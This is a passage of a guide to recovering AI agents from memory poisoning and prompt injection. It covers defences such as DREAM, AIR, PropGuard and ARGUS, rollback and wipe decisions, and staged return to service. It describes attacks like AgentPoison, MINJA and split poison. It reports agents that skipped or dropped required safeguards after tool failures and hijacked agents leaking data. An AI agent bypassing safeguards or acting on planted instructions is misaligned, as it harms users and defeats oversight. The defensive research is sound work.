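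MemAudit stopped working when too much of the store was poisoned. For the question-answering agent, it worked when 20% of the store was poisoned, but at 25% the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time. For the shopping agent, it worked at 15%, but at 24% the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. When an agent retrieves several poisoned memories together, the others can cause the same harm after one is removed. Poisoned memories that agree with each other also look less unusual. Tan and colleagues suggest a rollback or a clean-up of the whole store in such cases.

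The 12 poisoned records make up only 0.6% of the invented store, but they could all be about refunds. If the agent retrieves five memories for each question, a question about refunds could then bring up five poisoned records. Removing any one of them would let a sixth take its place, so all 12 could end up with an influence of zero. Responders should therefore check the share of poison among the memories retrieved for the affected questions, as well as in the whole store.

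Randomness can also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a poisoned memory causes harm in 80% of runs. If the software removes a harmless memory and runs the request once, there is a 20% chance that the agent will behave well anyway and the software will wrongly identify the harmless memory as the cause. *The Misattribution Gap*, another 2026 paper, describes a test that reduces this risk by running the request three times and taking the majority result. In this example, that lowers the chance of a wrong result from 20% to 10.4%.

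The test described in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) begins by confirming that the harm occurs reliably with the full memory store. It then removes memories one at a time, starting with those the agent retrieves most often, and stops at the first one whose removal prevents the harm. Each pass therefore finds at most one memory, so responders would have to delete it and repeat the test until other requests on the same subject no longer reproduce the harm.

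### Poison split across several records

An attacker can split a false claim across several memories that each look harmless. One might say that the company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the attacker's address as the newer server's. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of split poison and two simpler types. They removed the planted poison from the memories the agent retrieved, then ran the request again. The table shows how often a poisoned answer became clean.

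| Type of poison | Poisoned answers that became clean |
|---|---|
| One false record | 95.7% |
| A record that takes effect only in a particular situation | 92.2% |
| Several records that work together | 88.9% |

The researchers already knew where the poison was when they measured these rates, so a method that first has to find it will probably do worse. Even with that knowledge, about one in nine answers affected by split poison didn't become clean.

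Removing one record at a time can give an incomplete picture of split poison. Gao and colleagues therefore also remove records in pairs and calculate an interaction score:

interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both

If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, and the score is positive. If either record is enough on its own, only removing both stops the attack, and the score is negative. The average score in the experiment was 0.176, which suggests that the planted records usually depended on each other.

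When an attack needs every piece, a responder may delete one, see the harm stop and end the investigation. The other pieces stay in memory, so the attacker needs to replace only the deleted one. When any piece is enough, removing records one at a time may not reveal any of them. Testing pairs is practical for a small number of records, since five retrieved records make only ten pairs, but 100 make 4,950.

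If a memory takes effect only in a particular situation, responders have to test it by rerunning the request that went wrong. The memory may have almost no influence on a more ordinary request, so a test that used one could wrongly clear it.

### Lowering a memory's weight with DREAM

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes suppressing suspicious memories instead of deleting them. Its method, DREAM, gives each memory a weight between 0 and 1. The agent's search then ranks memories by this weight multiplied by their similarity to the question.

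To find suspicious memories, the software slightly changes the numbers that represent each one and calculates how stable it is. It then lowers the weight of any memory whose stability is far below average and raises the weight of stable memories that have proved useful. Each round multiplies a suspicious memory's weight by e^(−λ), where λ rises with the memory's suspicion score and falls with its past usefulness. With the best settings for one agent in the tests, a memory with a suspicion score of 0.5 and no history of usefulness would lose about 91% of its weight in one round.

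The table compares DREAM with four other defences on an agent that answers questions about hospital records, using GPT-5.4-mini and intensive-care data. AgentPoison, the first attack listed, plants records that a trigger phrase causes the agent to retrieve.

| Defence | AgentPoison success | MINJA success | Correct answers during the MINJA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| Perplexity filter, which looks for improbable text | 100% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
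| Language model that audits memories | 100% | 72.7% | 58.3% |
| Small trained classifier | 100% | 65.2% | 59.9% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares memories and isolates suspicious ones | 65.2% | 14.4% | 58.3% |
| DREAM | 2.1% | 1.6% | 77.0% |

DREAM also took 53% less time than A-MemGuard to answer a batch of ten questions and used 38% fewer tokens. But MINJA attacks on a general question-answering agent succeeded 12% of the time with DREAM and never with the language-model auditor.

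DREAM's method for finding poisoned memories may depend heavily on its settings. It adds together three measures, but two are calculated from the same similarity value, so one of them adds no new information about the memory. Yet leaving that one out raised AgentPoison's success rate on the hospital agent from 2.1% to 77.0%. Liu and colleagues also assume that only a small fraction of the memories are poisoned, the same condition that limits MemAudit.

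Lowering the retrieval weights of suspect records could be useful early in an incident, while responders are still deciding what to delete, because they can raise the weights again if they make a mistake. But a record with a lowered weight is still in the store, and the agent may retrieve it when few other memories match a question. Once responders have confirmed that a record is poisoned, they should delete it or block it from every search.

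### When to wipe everything

A full wipe is better when a missed record would cost more than the memories are worth. Suppose each good record in the invented store costs $2 to replace. A wipe then costs $3,976, while deleting only the web records costs $580 but leaves two poisoned ones. The wipe is worthwhile if the expected harm from those two is more than the $3,396 difference. An agent that issues refunds could easily cause that much harm, but one that only suggests meeting times probably couldn't.

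The rollback costs $696 at the same price per record. If the snapshot has a 10% chance of already containing poison, a wipe is cheaper only if the surviving poison would do more than $32,800 of harm. A reliable date for the first attack is therefore valuable, and operators can establish one more easily by keeping several snapshots and logging every write.

Responders should generally wipe the whole memory store when selective methods are unreliable. This happens when they have no source records and no snapshot from before the attack, when most of the memories the agent retrieves for important tasks are poisoned, or when they keep finding new poisoned records after each clean-up. A wipe is also an easy decision when the store holds only a few preferences that users can enter again.

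Published evidence gives little basis for estimating how long each method takes, so operators will have to time the methods themselves in a drill. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with persistent memory, found little research on rollback and recovery. None of the work it covered had set targets for recovery time or followed a system in production over a long period.

Responders can sometimes wipe only part of the system's memory. If each user has a separate store and the logs show that the malicious content reached only one, responders can clear that store. In a shared store, they could clear everything on the affected subject if they also check for records the agent has filed elsewhere.

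The operator can also wipe the live store and still recover the good records from a saved copy. The agent restarts with an empty memory, and staff review the copy, beginning with the records that users need most. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 17 hours to review all 2,000 records, but only 50 minutes for the 100 most important. The reviewers should work without the affected agent's help and copy facts into new records instead of restoring the old text, so they don't carry over any instructions mixed in with the facts.

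## Undoing an agent's actions and returning it to service

Cleaning an agent's memory doesn't reverse what the agent did while the memory was poisoned. In the invented support-desk incident, the agent emailed three customers' account details to a stranger and later issued an improper refund. Removing every trace of the false note would not undo either action.

### Why clearing the conversation is not enough

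*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information in its context and the changes it has made to the outside world. Clearing the conversation resets only the context. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, a changed file keeps its new contents, and a stranger who has read a password still knows it.

How much responders can undo depends on the action.

| Type of action | Example | What responders can do |
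|---|---|---|
| Reversible: they can restore the earlier state exactly | The agent changed a private file, and a saved copy exists | Put the saved copy back |
| Compensable: a further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | The agent told a customer that an order was cancelled | Send a correction |
| Irreversible: no later action can make up for it | The agent emailed a password to a stranger | Replace the password and warn the people affected |

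The same action can belong to different types. A company can probably recover a mistaken refund from a regular customer, but not from an attacker who has already emptied the account.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever makes the repair can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. If an agent pastes a secret into a public page, an editor can restore the old page, but the third condition has already failed.

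Sorting actions by reversibility is harder than it looks in the table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools and marked 115 of them irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class, so operators should treat such labels as provisional. Waghmare and Sufi's software sensibly treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

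### Undo commands that erase later work

Undoing even a reversible action can be risky if somebody has made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi had software edit a file and, in eight tests, added a later edit by a colleague. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight.

A merge did better. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's whenever the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

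Undoing an agent's action also removed people's later work in other tools. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In Git, which keeps successive versions of code, an undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the current version and left the agent's in place. Responders therefore need to check both that the agent's change is gone and that later work has survived.

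### How AIR responds inside the agent's own loop

People may take hours to find and reverse an agent's actions. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that makes the agent do this within seconds. An operator writes rules in ordinary language, and each rule names the tool that triggers it, describes the incident to look for, and specifies the repair.

In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file of user accounts into an unprotected folder. AIR then works as follows:

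1. **Detection.** After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent steps, and decides whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder.
2. **Containment and repair.** The agent follows the rule's instructions to delete the copy and check for others. It then abandons the original task.
3. **Prevention.** The agent writes a new rule against plans to copy system files into users' folders. In later tasks, AIR checks each plan against this rule before the agent acts.

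Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5: one that wrote and ran code, one that controlled a simulated household robot, and one that used a web browser. Many of the risky tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed to do them. The totals below are sums of the published results for each category of risk.

| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
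|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 |
| Household robot | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The code agent's perfect repair score covers only seven of its 25 categories. Xiao and colleagues counted the other 18, which accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents, as irreversible. They include posting sensitive files online or deleting them, where AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. They also include writing buggy code, which a programmer could often correct, so the line between reversible and irreversible is debatable. One category has 25 working prevention rules for only 19 detected incidents, so the code agent's last figure may be slightly too high.

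On average, AIR took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident, 11 to 26 to repair it and 36 to 94 to write the new rule, depending on the agent. It made harmless tasks take 44% longer for the robot agent and 40% longer for the browser agent. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. With a sample of 85, the true false alarm rate could also still be as high as about 3%.

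The agents repaired damage more often when they had written repair instructions. When they had to work out their own repairs, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. With instructions written by GPT-5 instead of a developer, the rates were 89% and 85%. Some of GPT-5's instructions called for restoring a deleted file when no copy existed.

AIR relies on the agent to judge its own actions, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent may also be able to persuade it that nothing is wrong. The browser tasks, which include phishing emails and websites, come closest to testing this, but they produced only 47 incidents. Xiao and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, which won't help if the hijacked agent is confident.

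The example rule for phishing also tells the agent to delete the email. An operator should have the agent quarantine it instead, since investigators will need the original.

### Tracing what a hijacked agent changed

AIR checks one step at a time, but responders often discover a hijacking only after many steps. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small separate model to reconstruct what happened. Another detector first supplies the step at which the agent seems to have left its task. The model then works backwards from there:

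1. It decides whether the step fits the user's task.
2. If the step doesn't fit, the model lists every change the agent successfully made.
3. It looks up the documentation of the affected apps and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
4. It moves to the previous step, and stops after several steps in a row that fit the task.
5. If the agent only read things, the software returns the conversation to the point before the hijacking. If the agent changed anything, the software sends a report to a person.

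The researchers tried this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that includes email and payments. They inserted a malicious instruction into the agent's conversation, and the table shows how much of its original task the agent then completed.

| Main agent and attack | No attack | Attack, no recovery | Attack, with the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hostile text removed by the rollback | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% |
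| GPT-4o, hostile text still in the apps | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, hostile text still in the apps | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% |

When the hostile text remained, the small model had to warn the restarted agent about it, but GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning.

These tests covered only hijackings in which the agent changed nothing. The software doesn't reverse changes, and training improved its sorting of them less than any other step. A language model graded the answers, and the score for sorting rose from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1, while the score for listing the changes rose from 0.53 to 0.90. A person should therefore check the sorting before anyone relies on it.

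That person should usually undo the latest change first and work backwards, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Databases have long used this method for multi-step jobs. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure.

Responders also need to find the injected text that started the attack. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports identifying the injection point in more than 85% of 45 cases where an attacker had planted the text in an earlier session. The paper calls this test exploratory, and the method works less well if the logs don't include the agent's reasoning. Logs also have to link each action to the memories that influenced it. According to *Always-On Agents*, systems that don't record this link when the agent acts can't use it for a rollback later.

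### PropGuard and bad content passed between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents that read each other's messages. If one accepts a false claim, the others may repeat it, and correcting the final answer leaves the claim in all their conversations. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such content back to where it entered.

PropGuard builds a graph with a node for each agent in each round of discussion and edges showing who read what. A fast scoring model picks the three most suspicious nodes using only the agents' answers. Starting from these nodes, a second model follows the edges and examines the messages, memories and tool results behind each answer. A third model decides which nodes are harmful. PropGuard treats the harmful nodes with no harmful node before them as the sources.

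The software then treats each source according to its type. It may suppress an instruction, clean a memory, or have a tool or agent produce its output again. Finally, every agent that a source could have influenced repeats its work in the original order.

With GPT-4o-mini agents connected at random, PropGuard gave these results:

| Attack | Compromised agents, no defence | Compromised agents, PropGuard | Tasks protected, no defence | Tasks protected, PropGuard |
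|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 44.7% | 18.3% | 55.0% | 83.3% |
| Hostile tool results | 48.3% | 7.3% | 51.7% | 96.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 45.7% | 7.7% | 53.3% | 93.3% |

Cutting off the harmful agents instead of repairing them protected only 76.7%, 86.7% and 85.0% of tasks, because it also removed useful information. Repair can tolerate some mistakes in identifying the harmful agents. In one memory attack, the scoring model picked only innocent agents as starting points, but the second model still found every real source, along with one innocent agent. After the software cleaned them all, the group reached the correct answer.

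PropGuard repairs messages and answers. If an agent had already emailed a customer, replaying its work could send a second email without removing the first. Before the replay, an operator would have to disconnect tools that send email or take similar actions, or replace them with stand-ins.

### When an agent works around a missing safeguard

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent can weaken security when it tries to recover from a tool failure and finish its task. They are not discussing clean-up after an injection, but an agent that returns to work with some tools disabled and some credentials revoked will run into many tool failures.

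Suppose an agent must scan a report for private data before uploading it, and the scanner is down. The agent may find another scanner, or it may upload the report unscanned. An attacker can cause the outage, for instance by using up a request limit that the scanner shares with other programs. The attacker sends the agent no instructions, so an input filter has nothing to detect.

Ma and colleagues ran seven models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and databases. In some of the 756 runs, they made tools fail, either at random or by targeting the tools that provided protection.

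| Condition | Runs with an unprotected action | Runs that dropped protection after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 33.5% | – |
| Random failures | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Failures of protective tools | 49.4% | 16.5% |

The first row is at least as worrying as the others because agents skipped a required safeguard in a third of the runs where everything worked. Models varied widely. When protective tools failed, DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the start in 25 of 36.

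The agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped protection after a failure, so an operator who checked only whether the task was completed would miss most of these cases. In a second experiment, agents planned unprotected actions in 68 runs even after a verification tool correctly reported that protection was missing.

The proposed safeguard, ARGUS, keeps the security requirements outside the agent's control. Each sensitive action has fixed conditions. An upload, for example, needs a scan and an authorisation for that exact file and destination, so editing the file afterwards invalidates the scan. If a tool fails, the agent can propose another plan, which ARGUS tests on copies. It would reject a plan that backs up a file only after changing it, for example. ARGUS then checks the conditions again immediately before each real action.

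In a further 864 runs with four models, protection was lost 97 times, but never in the 576 runs that used ARGUS. A correctly built gate should prevent every such loss, so the effect on ordinary work is more informative. When ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks during failures. When ARGUS also explained how to meet the missing conditions, the model safely finished 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35.

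ARGUS protects only the operations that an engineer has registered with it, and several of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025. The results are still a good reason not to let a recovering agent choose freely how to work around a disabled tool. The same caution applies to AIR, because its repairs also run through the agent's tools. AIR's tests didn't include deliberate tool failures, so an operator should put its repair actions behind the same checks as any others.

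### A staged return to service

Responders can bring the agent back in five stages. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Stage | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Rebuild from trusted copies | Small experiments, plus expert advice on what to include |
| Replace credentials | Expert advice, and scripted tests of withdrawn permissions |
| Replay the attack | Repeated rounds of the AIR tests |
| Restore read access | Indirect evidence from recorded agent runs |
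| Restore actions one at a time | Expert advice and judgement |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) advises using trusted copies to rebuild everything that can hold an instruction, including memory, plugins, start-up files and project settings. Backups should be out of the agent's reach, because an attacker who can alter them can plant malicious instructions that are restored with everything else. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends also keeping the earlier tool versions and settings, and testing the whole procedure in advance.

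Two experiments each cover part of this stage. *ElephantAgent* (2026) reports restoring an agent to its last clean checkpoint after an injection in 10 of 10 trials, in a median of 1.8 seconds. The checkpoint didn't include the agent's working files, so responders would have to check those separately. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested recovery after an ordinary update, not an attack. Once the agent's old standing instructions were restored, its results matched the original's as closely as two runs of the original matched each other.

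An agent restored to an earlier state has no record of what it did after that point, so it may pay the same bill twice. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. If the restored agent repeats a payment, the software returns the old result without paying again. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the payment until someone explicitly approves a new course of action.

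Responders should already have revoked exposed credentials during the attack, and should put new ones only into the rebuilt system, since the old system could leak them too. Matsuoka's advice to revoke credentials is based on analysis, not experiment, but Ma and colleagues tested a related problem using 112 scripted operations for which permission had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm after the agent made its plan. A version of ARGUS that checked permission only at the start allowed all 112, while one that checked again at the moment of action rejected them all. After the credentials are replaced, an engineer should try the old ones and confirm that every service refuses them.

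Responders can replay the captured attack, and reworded versions of it, against the rebuilt agent using stand-in tools. Xiao and colleagues ran the same risky tasks three times, and AIR added or refined its prevention rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

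The first set of rules left some incidents in every case, so one replay after a repair isn't enough. But the tasks were the same each time, so the final round is only weak evidence of how the rules would handle new attacks.

An agent with read-only access can still leak data through the web addresses it opens, and it may read another hostile document. Responders could restore access to internal records first and to the open web later.

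Waghmare and Sufi offer some support for this caution. They applied different approval policies to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A policy that required approval only when the agent changed something would have stopped the action in 18 of them. A policy that also checked for data leaving after the agent had read something would have stopped all 29. The 11 additional catches all depended on treating web reading as a possible leak. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the broader policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the first.

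An agent should regain its permissions one at a time, starting with reversible actions. The support agent might first be allowed to change ticket labels, then to reply to the customer who opened the ticket, and later to issue small refunds with a person's approval. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar ranking for everyday permissions, in which agents may take reversible actions on their own but need approval for those that are hard to recover from. They didn't test it as an order for returning agents to service.

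The length of each stage should depend on how often the agent uses the new permission. If a remaining fault shows up in 1% of refunds, staff would have to review about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At 20 refunds a day, that takes 15 days, so a week without trouble would be weak evidence that the fault is gone.

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, looking up customer records leaks nothing until the agent can also send email. Responders should therefore replay the attack each time they restore a tool, with all previously restored tools enabled.
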